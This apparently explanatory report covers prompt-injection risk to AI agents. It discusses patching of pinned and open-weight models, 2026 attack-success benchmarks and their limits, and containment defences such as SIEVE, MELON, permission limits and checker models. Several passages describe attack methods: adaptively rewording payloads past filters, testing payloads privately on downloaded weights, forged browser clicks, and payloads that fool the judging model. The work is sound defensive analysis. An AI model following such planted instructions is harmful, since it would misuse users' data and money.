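Companies often build a product on a pinned version of a model, which the provider agrees not to change, so that the product's behavior doesn't change suddenly. Repairing the latest version doesn't repair the pinned one, although the provider could put the same filter in front of both. The decline from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 shows that companies can also have security reasons for pinning.

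Downloaded weights are harder to repair. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) introduces a model whose weights anyone may download, copy and modify. Reflection can publish a better version, but it can't replace the copies on other people's machines. In Reflection's tests of other open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Flash carried out an injected instruction in 17.9% of 949 trials on one set of tasks, while the newer V4.1 Flash never did. An organisation that still runs V4 Flash on its own servers doesn't benefit from that improvement. Attackers can also download the weights and test payloads in private, whereas the provider of a hosted model has a chance to spot them testing.

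Some weaknesses are in the software around the model rather than in the model itself. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw in Anthropic's Claude for Chrome that let another browser extension forge a user's click and make the assistant read the user's email and documents. Claude for Chrome never checked whether the click was real, so retraining the model would not have fixed the flaw.

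An attacker can also reword the payload to get past a filter. Google found in 2025 that adaptive attacks made its baseline defences ineffective, according to The Hacker News. Nasr and co-authors (2025) similarly found that attacks adapted to each defence defeated many published academic defences. A defence that stops most old attacks may therefore still fail against an attacker who knows the defence and can keep trying.

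Unrepaired agents have plenty of time to find planted pages, since many pages in the Common Crawl survey had carried an injection for at least a year. A provider could plausibly add a filter within days, but better training usually has to wait for the next version of the model. Suppose that agents read a page at a steady rate for a year, that the provider repairs its model after 30 days, and that 10% of the reads come from agents that never receive the repair. The attacker still gets about 17% of the successes they would have had without the repair, and more than half of those come from the agents that never receive it.

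### Developers' results in 2026

The most comparable recent figures come from Gray Swan, which gives an attacker 15 attempts at each scenario. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the results in Anthropic's July system card. Attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded within those attempts 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Meta's Muse Spark was the most resistant model from another company, at 16.5%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was at 20.0%, hardly better than GPT-5.5 at 20.8%.

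The attack success rate against Opus 5 was 0.2% with one attempt. If a planted payload succeeded at the same rate, a million reads by agents able to act would still produce 2,000 successes.

By December, Google had caught up. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% against Gemini 4 Carbon, with Anthropic's models close behind. Open-weight models did far worse, with rates of 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Many of the agents that a provider can't update may therefore also be the easiest to hijack.

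OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect injections in a test of whether it prioritizes instructions correctly. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, contrasts this with 99.99% for direct injections.

Other tests measure the effect of additional safeguards. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, makes up to 200 attempts to get an agent to follow an injected instruction. Superalign, a personal site, reproduces Anthropic's Shade results for Claude Opus 4.6. Reflection instead used one fixed message, written as if it came from the user. It ran 11 models in its own harness, Mirror, with and without a short policy telling the agent to treat whatever its tools return as data. Its two task sets, MirrorDojo and MirrorDyn, are adapted from public benchmarks.

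| Model and task | Attacker | Attempts | Safeguards off | Safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen | Shade | 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | Shade | 200 | 0% | 0% |
| Beam, MirrorDojo | Fixed message | 1 | 3.1% | 0.3% |
| Inkling 1T, MirrorDojo | Fixed message | 1 | 43.4% | 1.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MirrorDyn | Fixed message | 1 | 38.6% | 11.6% |

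Mirror's policy is a few lines of text, but it worked remarkably well, and it lowered Beam's task completion rate on MirrorDojo by only one percentage point when there was no attack. But Reflection warns that the test doesn't measure resistance to attackers who adapt. The policy is also part of the harness, so people who download Beam and run it in another harness don't get the protection unless they copy the policy too.

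A single prompt injection attempt against Opus 4.6 operating a screen succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. The success rates for 200 attempts, about 79% and 57%, match 11 and 8 successes out of 14, so they may be based on very few scenarios.

Gray Swan also tested Beam with Shade, using 85 recorded sessions of coding agents and personal assistants. It replayed each session on Beam from the point where an outsider could have inserted text. Individual attempts rarely succeeded, but in most scenarios the search eventually found an attack that worked. An attacker can run the same kind of search before planting a payload, so the 200-attempt results are relevant to untargeted attacks even though a planted page can't revise itself. But the results show only that some text works in a particular session, and that text may fail in other people's sessions.

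Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes a test that more closely matches the situation of an attacker who plants a page. Google develops an injection, then measures its success across varied conversations that the attacker hasn't seen.

### Why these figures don't form a ranking

Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 had a success rate of 0.5% in the Gray Swan competition. Another Gray Swan test used attacks that The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* calls "very strong", and the success rate was 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. The competition also counted clumsy attempts and defined success more strictly, so comparing its 0.5% with another model's result on the stronger attacks would be misleading.

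The success rate for one number of attempts does not determine the rate for another. If every attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed 99% of the time, but the observed rate was 63%. Some scenarios are evidently much harder than others, and repeated attempts help little in those.

Which of two models has the lower attack success rate can depend on the tasks. In Reflection's tests without the policy, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra had a lower rate than Beam on MirrorDojo (1.2% against 3.1%) but a higher one on MirrorDyn (4.6% against 3.6%). Nemotron completed few tasks even without an attack, so it sometimes avoided harm by doing nothing. Muse Glimmer's rate was 3.0% on one set of tasks and 17.0% on the other, with the same harness and message.

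Attackers can also work better against some models than others. The version of Shade that attacked Beam had trained against Claude models, and Reflection advises caution in comparing Shade's results across models. Benchmarks change too. By December, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* included results from version 2.0 of its indirect injection benchmark, so the 2.0% for Opus 5 in July and the 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon may come from different attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol's 20.0% and GPT-6 Sol's 2.87% (implied by OpenAI's 97.13%) came from different tests, so the drop doesn't show a sevenfold improvement.

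An agent that resists every attack in a test may still be vulnerable. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5's browser agents succeeded in 129 scenarios. If attackers could break 2% of all such scenarios, a random sample of 129 would still include none of the breakable ones about 7% of the time. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who puts the success rate at "~0" when Opus 5 runs with injection detectors and Claude Code's Auto Mode, an automatic safety check that replaces requests for the user's approval. But *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a commissioned test of Auto Mode in which no attack succeeded in 72 scenarios, each run ten times. The researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack for the product, which succeeded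 in roughly 60 to 80% of a small number of attempts. Auto Mode is now the default, so many Claude Code users have the setup he attacked.

Developers also run or commission many of these tests. VentureBeat points out that Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to debug its own evaluation software and analyse the results, under time pressure. This is a good reason to give more weight to tests by outsiders, though it doesn't make the figures wrong.

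### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

Containment is meant to keep an agent from doing damage even when its model follows a payload. The main defences lower different terms of the yield formula: the number of reads (N), the share of agents able to act (a), the gain from each success (v) or the success rate (q).

| Defence | Term it lowers | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the page or keeping agents away from it | N | Agents may lose legitimate pages |
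| Training and filters | q | The agent may ignore or lose useful text |
| Checking actions against the user's request | q | Extra computation, and some legitimate actions blocked |
| Limiting permissions | a | The agent can't do tasks that need them |
| Confirming payments | a | The user has to be available and pay attention |
| Spending limits | v, and a for larger sums | The user must approve larger purchases |

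Combining defences multiplies their effects if they fail independently. Halving both a and q cuts the attacker's gross yield to a quarter.

A harness can keep untrusted content from controlling an agent's actions by planning the task from the user's request before the agent reads anything else. *SIEVE*, by Liang, Hu and colleagues, builds on this idea with a system that first works out which tools the task should need, in what order, and where each value should come from. If a user asks the agent to transfer $50, the amount must be 50. If the user asks it to use a figure from a particular field in a record, a number from anywhere else doesn't match. Ordinary code checks each action against the plan and allows those that match.

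A rigid plan would block too much, because agents often learn what they need to do only as they work. When an action doesn't match the plan, or the code can't determine whether it does, SIEVE calculates a score between 0 and 1. 70% of the score comes from a language model's judgement of whether the action is necessary for the task. The other 30% depends on the action's risk, the reliability of its source, and how closely the agent's stated reason resembles the user's request. SIEVE approves actions that score at least 0.8, blocks those that score 0.5 or below, and asks the user about the rest.

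In one benchmark, attacks on agents with SIEVE succeeded in 5.94% of runs, and the agents completed 97.5% of tasks when there was no attack. In another, the figures were 0.34% and 87.63%. In both benchmarks, a simulated user answered the requests for confirmation, and a hurried person might approve more of them.

The judging model is a weak point. If it gives an action full marks, the total is at least 0.7, so SIEVE can't block the action outright. The judge's input includes the record of what the agent has read, which may contain the payload. If the judge and the agent run on the same model, a payload that fools one may well fool the other.

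MELON, an earlier defence that Liang and colleagues describe, repeats the agent's work with the user's request hidden. If the agent makes the same tool call without the request, something it read probably caused the call. The drawback is that the agent has to run more than once.

Limiting permissions doesn't depend on recognising an attack. An agent without a payment tool can't buy the fake $3 licence, however persuasive the page is. An agent that labels new GitHub issues needs permission to add labels but not to read access tokens. Limiting permissions reduces usefulness most for general-purpose assistants, which people buy because they can do many things.

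Requiring confirmation keeps the tool available but makes a person approve each payment. It works best when the request is clearly out of place. Most users would refuse to send a stranger $5,000, but a developer might well approve the $3 licence. Frequent confirmation requests also encourage people to turn them off. The flaw in Claude for Chrome was most serious for users who had chosen to let the assistant act without asking.

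### Moving agents to a second model

A shared model gives an attacker more reason to test payloads, but dividing agents among several models can increase the number of successful attacks if some models are less resistant than others. In the Gray Swan competition, attacks succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against the most resistant model and 8.5% against the least resistant. If all agents use the most resistant model, 1,000 attempts produce 5 successes. If half the agents move to the least resistant model, 1,000 attempts split evenly between the two produce 45 successes (2.5 against the first and 42.5 against the second).

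Adding a second model may not hinder an attacker who tests payloads first either. In the earlier invented example, the best of 50 payloads succeeded in 37% of reads with one model and 22% with two. Suppose the second model is weaker, and each payload has a 50% chance of working on it instead of 5%. The best of 50 then succeeds in about 34% of reads, nearly as many as with one model. An untested payload succeeds in 11% of reads instead of 2%, so the weaker model mainly helps attackers who don't test their payloads.

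Dividing agents between models makes more sense when the models are about equally resistant. By December 2026, Google's and Anthropic's best models seem to have become about equally resistant on Gray Swan's benchmark, so an organisation could use both without greatly increasing its average losses. A harness can also narrow the gap between models, as Mirror's policy did for Inkling, at least against a fixed message. With a narrower gap, it would be safer to use more than one model as insurance against a bad update or an attack that hijacks many agents at once.

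The models must also fail on different texts, and equal scores don't show that they do. In the competition, attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 often worked on the other models too. Moving agents from Opus 4.5 to one of those models would have offered little protection from those attacks and exposed the agents to many others.

A second model is more useful for checking the first than for running some of the agents. Suppose the agent runs on the model that fails in 0.5% of attempts, and another model must approve each action. If the checker wrongly approves 8.5% of harmful actions, independently of the agent's failures, 1,000 attempts produce about 0.4 successes instead of 5. If the two models' failures are correlated and the checker approves 60% of the harmful actions, the total is still only 3. Even a weak checker can't add successes, because it can only block actions, whereas running half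 the agents on the same model would raise the total to 45.

The checker adds delay and expense, and it will sometimes block legitimate actions. It also needs enough information to judge them. A checker given only the user's request and a proposed $3 payment can't determine whether the library really requires a licence, and reading the page to find out would expose it to the payload.
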